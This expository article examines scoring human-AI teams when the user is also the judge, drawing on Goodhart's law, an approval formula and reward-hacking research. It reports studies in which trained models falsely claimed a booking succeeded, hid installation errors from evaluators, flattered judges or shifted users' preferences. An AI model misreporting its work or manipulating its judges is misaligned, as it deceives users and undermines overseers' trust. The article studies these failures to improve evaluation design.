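# Scoring human-AI teams when the human teammate is also the judge

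## Human-AI teams, their scores and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Human-AI team evaluation means giving a person and an AI system a task to do together and scoring the joint result. In most AI benchmarks, a model answers alone, and its answers are marked by a program or against an answer key. When a person takes part, the easiest way to get a score is from that person, who can accept or reject a suggestion, click a thumbs-up, or state how confident they are in the result. But working with the system may have changed their judgement as well as their work. Research on this problem draws on AI evaluation and on Goodhart's law, an observation from economics about what happens to a measure when people use it as a target.

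Suppose a programmer has to write a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The programmer asks a coding assistant for it, accepts the suggestion, runs the code, sees it connect, and reports having solved the task securely. But the code never checks that the name on the server's certificate matches the server, so an attacker on the network can present a certificate for a different server and intercept the traffic.

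Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) observed this repeatedly in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 professional Java developers two security tasks, one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. (Copilot then ran on GPT-4o, a model now several generations old.) In the encrypted-connection task, all 22 developers who had Copilot produced code that ran, taking 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 for those who worked unaided. Two reviewers with security experience then checked every submission by hand. None of the 22 programs was fully secure. All lacked the name check, and 18 used an outdated encryption protocol or left the version unspecified. Only one of the 22 developers disagreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely".

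The study found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments, so it does not show that Copilot caused the overconfidence. None of the 22 developers who did the same task unaided wrote a secure program either, and only three recognised that their code was insecure. Copilot did help developers write code that worked, which they could see for themselves. On a harder task, in which the program had to get permission to read a Gmail inbox, 20 of 22 developers got working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, but the security flaws hardly changed. If the researchers had relied on the developers' own assessments, they would have recorded mostly secure code in both conditions.

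### Team evaluation and its scoring rule

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls this kind of test a centaur evaluation and argues that machine-learning researchers should run many more of them. Benchmarks direct research, and those without people in them direct it towards replacing people. A team evaluation can also directly measure whether a system is helpful or interpretable, which a test of a model alone cannot do.

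The project's web page, *AI should not be an imitation game* from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists three required components. The first is the human, meaning who takes part and what training they may have. The second is the interface, which determines what the person and the model can see and do and how they submit their work. The third is the scoring rule, which turns outcomes into a number and sets limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Transcripts of the session are optional.

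Haupt and Brynjolfsson summarise such a test with a production function, the device economists use to relate a firm's inputs to its output:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here i is the model under test, K is the budget of tokens or computing power, L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is the performance of the team. Setting one input to zero gives the baselines, fᵢ(0, L) for the person alone and fᵢ(K, 0) for the model alone. Uplift is the gain over a baseline. If a developer alone fixes four bugs in an hour, the model alone fixes five, and the two together fix seven, the uplift is three over the developer alone and two over the model alone. The partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂L and ∂fᵢ/∂K give the value of one more minute and one more token, respectively.

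The formula doesn't specify who measures Y. It could be an examiner with an answer key, a panel of strangers, or the participant. The choice matters because uplift is a difference between two values of Y. Suppose the participant measures Y and overrates the work by some amount b. If b is the same with and without the AI, it cancels out of the uplift. If working with the AI makes b larger, the increase counts as uplift and could not be detected from any of the other quantities. A score is circular when the AI can raise it by improving the judge's opinion of the work without improving the work. The Stanford lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so it has not yet shown how it would choose who measures Y in a particular case.

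Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for testing teams in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, but are more specific about what to measure, proposing thirteen metrics in three groups.

| Dimension | Metric | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Outcome quality | Accuracy, creativity and usefulness of the results |
| | Efficiency | Time and resources spent |
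| | Robustness | Stable performance across conditions |
| | Innovation | Novelty of the solutions |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction | User experience, by standard questionnaires |
| | Skill enhancement | What the person learns |
| | Cognitive load | Mental effort |
| | Trust calibration | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| | Agency | The person's sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency | How much back-and-forth the work takes, and how smoothly turns pass |
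| | Shared awareness | How well the partners understand each other and share the same picture of the task |
| | Adaptability | Response to the partner's needs |
| | Error resilience | Recovery from mistakes and misunderstandings |

A clock can measure time spent, but satisfaction and the sense of control are states of the user. A questionnaire is the right instrument for them because nobody is better placed than the user to report them. Evaluators go wrong when they treat satisfaction as evidence of outcome quality, which appears in the same table but takes more work to establish.

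Some of the metrics could rest on either an outside opinion or the user's own verdict, depending on who does the judging. For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, with four conditions: human alone, AI alone, and the two together either in real time or in turns. Code quality would be measured by test coverage and "review acceptance", meaning whether a reviewer approves the change. That approval is an outside opinion unless the reviewer is the participant, in which case it is another user verdict. Trust calibration would combine how often participants accept or override the AI's suggestions with how often they are right to do so. A log can record the frequency, but measuring correctness requires someone who knows which suggestions were good.

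Kulveit and colleagues see part of this difficulty. Researchers in human-computer interaction have validated instruments for trust and mental effort, but these need surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and they do not scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Signals from usage logs do scale, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that one must establish that such a signal measures what one claims before optimising against it. This order matters because of Goodhart's law.

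### Goal, metric and the four forms

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart stated that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of the law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the slogan covers several distinct failures and give a simple model of each.

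Manheim and Garrabrant's models start with a regulator, meaning whoever makes the decision. The regulator has a true goal G but cannot observe it, so it acts on a metric M. They reserve the word "metric" for a measure somebody uses to make decisions. Both G and M assign a number to every possible state of the world, and the regulator picks a cutoff c and keeps only the states in which M is at least c. In a team evaluation, the states might be candidate AI models. G would then be the correctness of the code that people write with each model, and M would be the average rating those people give it.

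**Regressional Goodhart** follows from any imperfection in the metric. The model is

M = G + noise

with the noise drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A state with a high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had lucky noise, so G tends to fall short of M. If G and the noise are independent, centre on zero and have equal spread, a score of 4 predicts a true value of only 2. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses basketball as its example. Height goes with ability and really does help, yet the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

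Only a perfect metric would remove this effect. The effect is still the mildest of the four, because the option with the highest M remains the best bet and the regulator only overestimates its value. Garrabrant suggests choosing by one proxy and then estimating the true value with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's. A thumbs-up and a confidence rating from the same user would not have independent errors, since one mistaken belief can raise both.

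**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches a region in which the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. In the simplest model, G equals M + x when M is below a threshold a, and M + y when M is above it. A regulator who has only seen values below a can learn x perfectly and still know nothing about y. Choosing players by height, for example, works over the ordinary range but fails badly at the extreme. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from model insufficiency, in which one relationship holds everywhere but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it, as when a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a curve.

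In both of these forms the regulator only chooses among states that already exist. In **causal Goodhart**, the regulator acts to raise M, and the action breaks or bypasses the link between M and G. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height and basketball skill go together, and takes up basketball. Selecting cases where M is already high avoids this problem, so a scout who looks for tall people among good basketball players will find them.

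Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this failure can happen. The regulator may act on a shared cause of M and G. For example, when a teacher drills general test-taking skill, two tests that used to agree agree less well. The regulator may instead fix some variable on the path from G to M, after which M carries no information about G. In the third case, metric manipulation, the regulator sets M directly and leaves everything else as it was. This is the crudest of the three and matters most for scores that users supply. A teacher does it by rewriting the grades, and a software company does it by making "accept" the easiest key to press and then counting acceptances.

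**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second actor. In one version, an agent with its own goals knows which metric the regulator will use and arranges for high values of M to serve those goals instead. Garrabrant's example is aspiring professional players who lie about their height. In the other version, the cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by paying for M. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the agent's goal changes from G_A to G_A + M_R, its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then looks for and changes Y, another cause of the metric that was constant or invisible when the regulator designed the scheme. Nobody bred cobras before the reward, so the number of dead cobras was a fair measure of hunting.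 In a team evaluation, Y could be the judge's mood or beliefs.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful. It includes rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place, rewards with the right maximum but bad incentives on the way there, and agents who corrupt the reporting. The response also objects that this category refers to agents while the other three refer to statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four are mutually exclusive or cover every case. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper itself describes the adversarial form as less clear than the others. He added, drawing on later work, that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

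That reply suggests a way to keep the adversarial category. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" name mechanisms, while "adversarial" means that somebody gains by triggering one. On this reading, the cobra effect is metric manipulation by people who stand to collect a reward. For any user-supplied score, we can ask which mechanism threatens it and, separately, whether anyone gains from triggering that mechanism.

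The same response argues that the regressional form is not Goodhart's law. Height was an imperfect measure of players' ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, because seven-foot players are still better on average than six-foot ones. This is a fair reading of Strathern's sentence, but the regressional form still belongs in an account of scoring, because an evaluator who reports the winning model's rating as its true quality will overstate that quality.

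### Measuring with a metric and optimising against it

Goodhart's law applies once somebody chooses among options by their scores, or changes something to raise a score. A company that surveys its users once and does nothing with the average is only measuring. The average may be badly wrong, as the developers' judgments of their own code were, but that is ordinary measurement error. A metric can pass every check when it is only used to measure and still fail when it is used to choose or improve things, because the checks covered only cases that nobody had yet selected for their scores or altered to raise them.

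Reinforcement learning is an automated, prolonged form of this optimisation. As OpenAI describes its procedure, developers give a language model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward is the metric M, and what the developers want is G. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build the reward from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks, and early in training a high reward goes with real quality. Later, a high reward may no longer indicate real quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. This requires no intent from the model, since each update strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not it was honest work.

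A score can rise while the true goal does not improve at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment with legal reasoning models in which one reward favoured surface features, such as citations and legal phrasing, and a second stood for the true goal. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the first rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the second stayed flat near zero. In the second half of training, they averaged 1.02 and 0.03. No user supplied these scores, and surface features are an easy target, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with human judges. A developer who tracked only the first reward would have seen steady improvement.

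Kulveit and colleagues think their programme can proceed without first solving the problem of validating signals. They argue that strong team benchmarks will give people a reason to improve team performance, and that the improvement may come from better data or the software around a model, without any training on the signal. But avoiding training does not seem to be enough. A developer who tries forty versions of a prompt and ships the one with the highest satisfaction score has optimised for that score without training anything, and regressional and extremal Goodhart both apply to that choice.

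The damage done by optimising a metric depends on the shape of the metric's error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and the error ξ is independent of G, and study the options with the very highest M. They call Goodhart's law weak when increasing M further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The flat line in *Better Call Reward* fits the weak description.

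In one of their cases, a plateau arises when G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. With that distribution, knowing that an error exceeds some value gives no information about how far it exceeds it. Beyond a certain cutoff, requiring a higher M therefore selects only for larger errors, and the average G stays the same.

With normally distributed errors, the metric loses its value extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, the correlation between M and G can turn negative among the top scorers, so that a higher score predicts a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if M and G have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent can already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the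 limit is about 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their rough bound implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative down to about the best one in fifty billion.

These figures assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that the effect is benign when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. M gradually stops tracking G among the top scorers, but G keeps rising as M does. This is close to what the critic of the regressional form had in mind. They also construct a case in which large errors go with low true values. In that case, G falls towards its minimum as M rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The result that heavier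 tails are worse therefore applies to independent errors and is not a general rule.

User verdicts are unlikely to satisfy independence. In the encrypted-connection task, every flaw the developers overlooked was in code that ran, and the evidence they had was that the code ran. An evaluator also can't look up the right tail, because Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications as future work. Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful.

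The system under test may also change the people who produce the metric. Maier and colleagues call this performativity and give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do, but they leave it out of their formal argument because the theory is still too preliminary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the strong form of Goodhart's law even in a very simple simulation where an algorithm's recommendations shift a user's preferences. A test on a fixed dataset would have missed it, because fixed data do not react to the algorithm.

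## What makes a team score circular

An AI system can raise the score its user gives either by improving the work, which the user then notices, or by changing what the user believes or feels about the work. The second route, called the influence path, can raise the score even if the work is no better. A score is circular when this path is open, meaning that a person supplies the score and the AI under evaluation can change that person's judgement by means other than better work.

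Circularity in this sense is a property of the scoring arrangement, so a circular score may still happen to be accurate. Similarly, an exam is insecure if candidates can get the answer key, even if none of them do.

One change to the work can use both routes at once. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses this problem in AI review of scientific papers. An author who rewrites the discussion section may explain a limitation more clearly, or may lead the reviewer to discount a weakness that is still there, and either can raise the review score. The paper's test is what the author changed and why the evaluator responded differently, and it accepts changes that make the work easier to assess. In the encrypted-connection task, a code comment warning that the program does not check the server's name would have passed this test, while a comment announcing a secure connection would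 have failed it.

### Random error, fixed bias and self-grading

Random error also makes a score differ from the quality of the work, but the AI cannot influence it. If a user hits the wrong button one time in twenty, the AI cannot turn those slips to its advantage by changing how it answers. Reinforcement learning tolerates a good deal of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with a deliberately unreliable checker. When the checker rejected 5 per cent of right answers and accepted 5 per cent of wrong ones, the model's best average score on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) was 0.892. With both error rates at 30 per cent, it was 0.869. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little, but these errors clearly did not ruin the training.

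A fixed bias cancels out of comparisons and the uplift, where "fixed" means that the AI can't change how much the bias affects the score. A user who always prefers longer answers has a stable bias, but the AI can still raise that user's score by writing more, so the score is circular.

The AI may not need to change anyone's mind to score well. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a human evaluator who faces two AI systems, one informed and one not. If the reward simply followed the evaluator's belief about which system was informed, the uninformed one would do best by shifting towards moderate answers, which are more likely to agree with what the evaluator privately knows. The paper interprets this as a form of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In the model, the evaluator can counteract this incentive by actively choosing which system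 to reward.

When an AI grades its own answers, whatever misled it as author may mislead it again as grader, so the dependence between the two roles exists from the start. With a team score, the judge starts out separate from the AI and may be perfectly competent. The dependence develops during the session, as the AI influences the user. Testing the user's judgement beforehand, on work made without the AI, would therefore not reveal it.

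### The approval formula

Take the simplest kind of verdict, in which the user either approves an output or rejects it. Let q be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the user approves, and f the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that the user approves. Then

approval = q·a + (1 − q)·f

The first term counts the right outputs that the judge passes, and the second counts the wrong outputs that the judge passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent equation for AI models that mark the answers of other models. The equation holds for any judge who says yes or no. Three invented assistants illustrate what it implies.

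| Assistant | Outputs that are right (q) | Right outputs approved (a) | Wrong outputs approved (f) | Approval | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% | 23% |
| B | 60% | 95% | 65% | 83% | 31% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% | 9% |

B is right exactly as often as A, but its approval is 13 points higher, mostly because its users approve more wrong outputs. C is right more often than either, but it has the lowest approval because it leaves its users more alert to mistakes. Cutting false approval from 40 to 20 per cent, with correctness still at 60 per cent, lowers A's approval by 8 points. Increasing correctness from 60 to 70 per cent then raises approval by only 7 points.

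Nobody can work out the assistant's true accuracy from the approvals alone, because the formula has three unknowns and the data supply only one number. An approval rate of 70 per cent fits assistant A, but it also fits an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time with a judge who never errs, or an assistant that is never right with a user who approves 70 per cent of its output. Collecting more verdicts would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge who approves everything, so that the score is 100 per cent whatever the true accuracy. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial case in which an AI judge checked agents that handle transactions and reported no failures in one batch. Without independent human data, a reported failure rate of zero puts no bound on the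 true rate.

The direction of the error depends on how good the work is. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, approval overstates correctness when q is below f/(f + 1 − a) and understates it above that point. The threshold is 80 per cent for A, 93 per cent for B and 67 per cent for C. A and B are below their thresholds, so approval overstates their correctness by 10 and 23 points respectively. C is just above its threshold, so approval understates its correctness by one point.

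If somebody supplies a and f, the formula can be turned round:

q = (approval − f) / (a − f)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. The evaluator has to estimate a and f from cases whose correctness is known independently. Using the same estimates for every assistant is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is right. The influence path breaks that condition. An evaluator who measured a and f on assistant A and applied them to B would get (0.83 − 0.40)/0.50, or 86 per cent correct, when the true figure is 60. Applying them to C gives 58 per cent, so C, the best assistant, ranks below A even after the correction.

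Something very similar happens with AI judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models mark answers by two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from a standard benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other, because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when marking Gemma. Correcting each judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points. Fiedler did not train either model to please the judges, so a judge's error rates can differ enough between systems to reverse a ranking even without any optimisation.

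### What the score rewards

The formula also shows what a developer gains from each kind of change. With the other quantities fixed, one more point of correctness adds a − f points of approval, and one more point of false approval adds 1 − q. For A, these are 0.5 and 0.4, so improving correctness raises approval slightly more. For B, they are 0.3 and 0.4, so misleading the user raises it more. For C, they are 0.7 and 0.3. Because f is subtracted in a − f, each gain in false approval lowers the reward for being right. If the user stops telling right from wrong, a equals f and correctness adds nothing. One more point in the share of right outputs the user recognises adds q points of approval, and an assistant can achieve this honestly by explaining its work well.

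The difference a − f has a name in statistics, Youden's index J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make it the centre of a theory of training with unreliable rewards. They study a common algorithm that takes several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, compares each score with the group's average, and strengthens whatever scored above it. In their model, the share p of bad answers changes over time as

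dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens. If J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and accuracy began to fall where the theory put the boundary, at J = 0.

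All three assistants have a positive J, but the result treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose users approve right answers 90 per cent of the time, plain wrong answers 20 per cent, and a rare, persuasive kind of wrong answer 95 per cent. At first the average false-approval rate is close to 20 per cent and J is about 0.7, so training drives out the plain wrong answers and correctness rises. Once only right answers and persuasive wrong ones remain, J is −0.05, and by the same equation the wrong ones eventually replace the right ones. Random error can't cause this reversal, because it doesn't favour one kind of wrong answer over another. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift as the model and its judge change together, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

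### Four premises

The argument that a circular score will mislead somebody has four premises. The first is that the AI affects the judge, which is hard to deny when the AI drafts the work, explains it and decides what the user sees. The second is that the score depends on the judge. This is necessarily true of anything users supply, but false of, say, a log that records whether a program compiled.

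The third premise is that optimisation takes whichever route is easier. The score doesn't show which route was taken, so a training update can't depend on it, and a developer who chooses among prompts by their ratings can't tell the two routes apart.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) applied this premise in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. In all but one of the settings, the original version of the same model supplied those verdicts. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip (for example,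 by questioning whether to visit New York in that weather), or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. It had behaved properly almost always before training, and its behavior changed after only a few rounds.

In another setting, a therapy-style chat, the researchers had most users give sound feedback and a minority reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and misbehaved only with them. This would barely change an average false-approval rate.

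These simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers built them to. Williams and colleagues say only that such feedback is plausible for certain minorities of real users. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the third premise, but it leaves open how often the fourth premise holds, that influence is sometimes the easier route to a higher score. That must vary by task. The booking tool was broken, so there was no honest way to get a higher score. A programmer whose code crashes on the first run is hard to fool, and the coding-tool company Cursor argues similarly that real users expose cheating. The missing name check in the encrypted-connection task caused no crash, so creating a false impression there took almost no effort.

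### Teaching, taste and the user's authority

Some assistants change the judge for the better. A tutor that shows a programmer how to spot an unchecked certificate lowers f, and by the formula its own approval falls too. The AI is still influencing the judge, so the score is still circular, but the error counts against the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots, so banning influence would be the wrong response. The evaluator needs to know whether the user has become better or worse at telling right from wrong, which is given by the sign of the change in a − f.

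At the other end, the user's taste is the only standard for the work. If someone asks for a wallpaper pattern for their own bedroom and likes the result, there is no separate fact about whether the pattern is right. The user's approval is both the goal and the metric, so an output they approve can't be wrong. This holds only for the part of the verdict that is taste. If the user likes the pattern partly because the assistant wrongly said the paper was washable, they can still approve a wrong output.

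Users have the final say over their goals, as in the wallpaper case, but they can be wrong about whether a goal has been met. Products exist to serve their users, and an evaluator who overrules a satisfied user may simply be imposing other preferences. In the encryption study, however, the reviewers judged the code by the developers' own aim and found flaws the developers had overlooked. An evaluation can still leave the final judgment to the user by asking whether they would approve if they knew what the assistant had got wrong or left out. A developer shown the missing name check would presumably withdraw their approval, while the owner of the wallpaper might still approve.

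That test fails when the AI has changed what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, which is easier to do by soothing her worries about health than by continuing to encourage good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves even when told the whole story, though she would have been horrified before the assistant changed her views.

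To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues modify the standard mathematical model of decision-making, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. In their version, the reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same person can therefore score the same step differently as their state changes. In their simplest example, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores exposure at −100 in his original state and at +100 once it has converted him. An AI that maximises the scores Bob gives at each moment will expose him, because the initial loss is more than recovered by the third step. An AI that uses only the scores from his initial state leaves him alone, but it would work to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

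Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Pays the AI to make the user easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end, judging everything before | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial | The user at the start | Locks the user in, and can still push them elsewhere |
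| Natural shifts | The user as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving the user's judgement beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unaltered | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user now, for the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged | One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
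| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the user could become, each of which must be at least as well off as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A rating at the end of a session follows the final rule, and a click on each suggestion is close to the real-time or myopic one. All of these let a user who has been changed endorse the change. Asking users to write down their standards before they begin would follow the initial rule, but it would hold someone who has legitimately learned something to a view they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues also show that mathematics alone cannot determine which rule to use. Bob's example can be retold with the same numbers so that most people would welcome the influence. An evaluator of work that depends on taste has to say which version of the user's standards the score reflects, and defend that choice on other grounds.

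### Processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues had earlier examined a more basic question, namely when an AI can steer the very process that tells it what to aim for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong and colleagues, treats an agent that learns its reward function from people while already acting on it. The process is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols,

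P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments μ

where R is a possible reward function and h the history of what the agent has done and seen. A weaker property is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever it does.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and takes the answer as final. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the answer, and the process is riggable. Even with a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is greater than 1.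 The child therefore accepts a loss that brings no benefit by the standards of either career.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran a small simulation of this, with an agent that moved around a grid and could visit either parent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as the agent hadn't asked, the learning process treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the agent went straight for the banker's money. It scored itself 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The equivalent in a team is an assistant that never asks a clarifying question whose answer would make the task harder.

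An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a chess-playing agent gets its reward for a white or a black win, and the agent can swap the two rewards beforehand without changing the side it plays. Swapping doesn't change the average over coin flips, but the agent does it because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A check for shifts in users' average standards could miss this kind of manipulation.

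Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the agent must maximise what the person *would* have written had nobody switched it on, because tampering with the envelope no longer changes the target. For a team score, this would mean applying the standard the user would have held without the assistant. Nobody can observe that standard directly, though a grader who took no part in the work comes closer to it than the user does. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Most users would still want to be able to modify it, since they often find out what they want by seeing drafts.

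### Judges who see only part of what happened

An AI can also mislead a judge whose wishes never change. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. In the paper's analysis, the evaluator sees only some of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Training then maximises how good the work looks to an evaluator with that belief.

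In the first example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs graphics software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can have the system discard error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. The evaluator then has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the step. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide failures. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than it would under the best policy, which makes the agent look better.

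A more suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who takes silence as a sign that the agent skipped the step will reward a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not read one. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work but makes the work less valuable. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what comes next. In the approval formula, deceptive inflation raises f, while overjustification raises a by using effort that could have gone into the work.

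Under fairly general conditions, a policy that looks best without being best provably must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any policy that is best without looking best. The theorem does not depend on flattery or a gullible user. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that the evaluator chooses sensibly given their beliefs, and that the agent cannot simply announce that everything went well. A chat assistant can make that announcement, so it has an easier way to look good.

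Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes does not always help. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. Lang and colleagues retrained their agents with the evaluator's beliefs built into the model. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, though they consider one of those successes luck. A successor, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), defines interference more generally, as any action by an assistant that leaves the human with a less informative signal about the state of the world than another available action would have. Discarding error messages fits that definition, and arguably so does writing a summary that omits a failed test.

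### Causal or adversarial

Theorists disagree about which form of Goodhart's law this is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an AI that could make people very easy to satisfy by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. They suggest that this human manipulation problem might be extremal, because the options with the very highest scores tend to be manipulative, or causal, because intervening breaks the link between the score and what people want. They also suggest that it might be a fifth form.

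The causal reading best explains what makes team scores circular. Manheim and Garrabrant place a variable on the path from goal to metric, and in a user-supplied score that variable is the user's belief about the work. Setting that belief directly makes the score uninformative, and even nudging it makes the score less informative. A designer who rewrites an assistant's replies in a more confident tone, and sees approval rise, has influenced that belief, whether or not anyone intended it.

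If the designer only rewards approval and training produces the confident tone, the case becomes adversarial. It is then a cobra effect, because the reward now drives the same mechanism.

The fault is harder to find when it came from training than when a designer introduced it. A designer who changed the tone has a record of the change and can reverse it. Training leaves no such record, and the usual tests may not reveal the fault either. When Williams and colleagues ran standard checks for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, the results were often no worse than before the training.

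## Acceptance rate

Acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. It became a popular measure of coding assistants because programmers produce the data as they work. Each suggestion appears as grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab or dismisses it by pressing Escape or continuing to type. The editor logs each of these events, so a company can collect millions of judgments without surveying programmers.

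The user accepts or rejects each suggestion, so the approval formula applies, and the rate can rise just because users accept more wrong suggestions. A weakness specific to acceptance rate is that the assistant decides when to make a suggestion, so it controls the denominator.

### What an acceptance records

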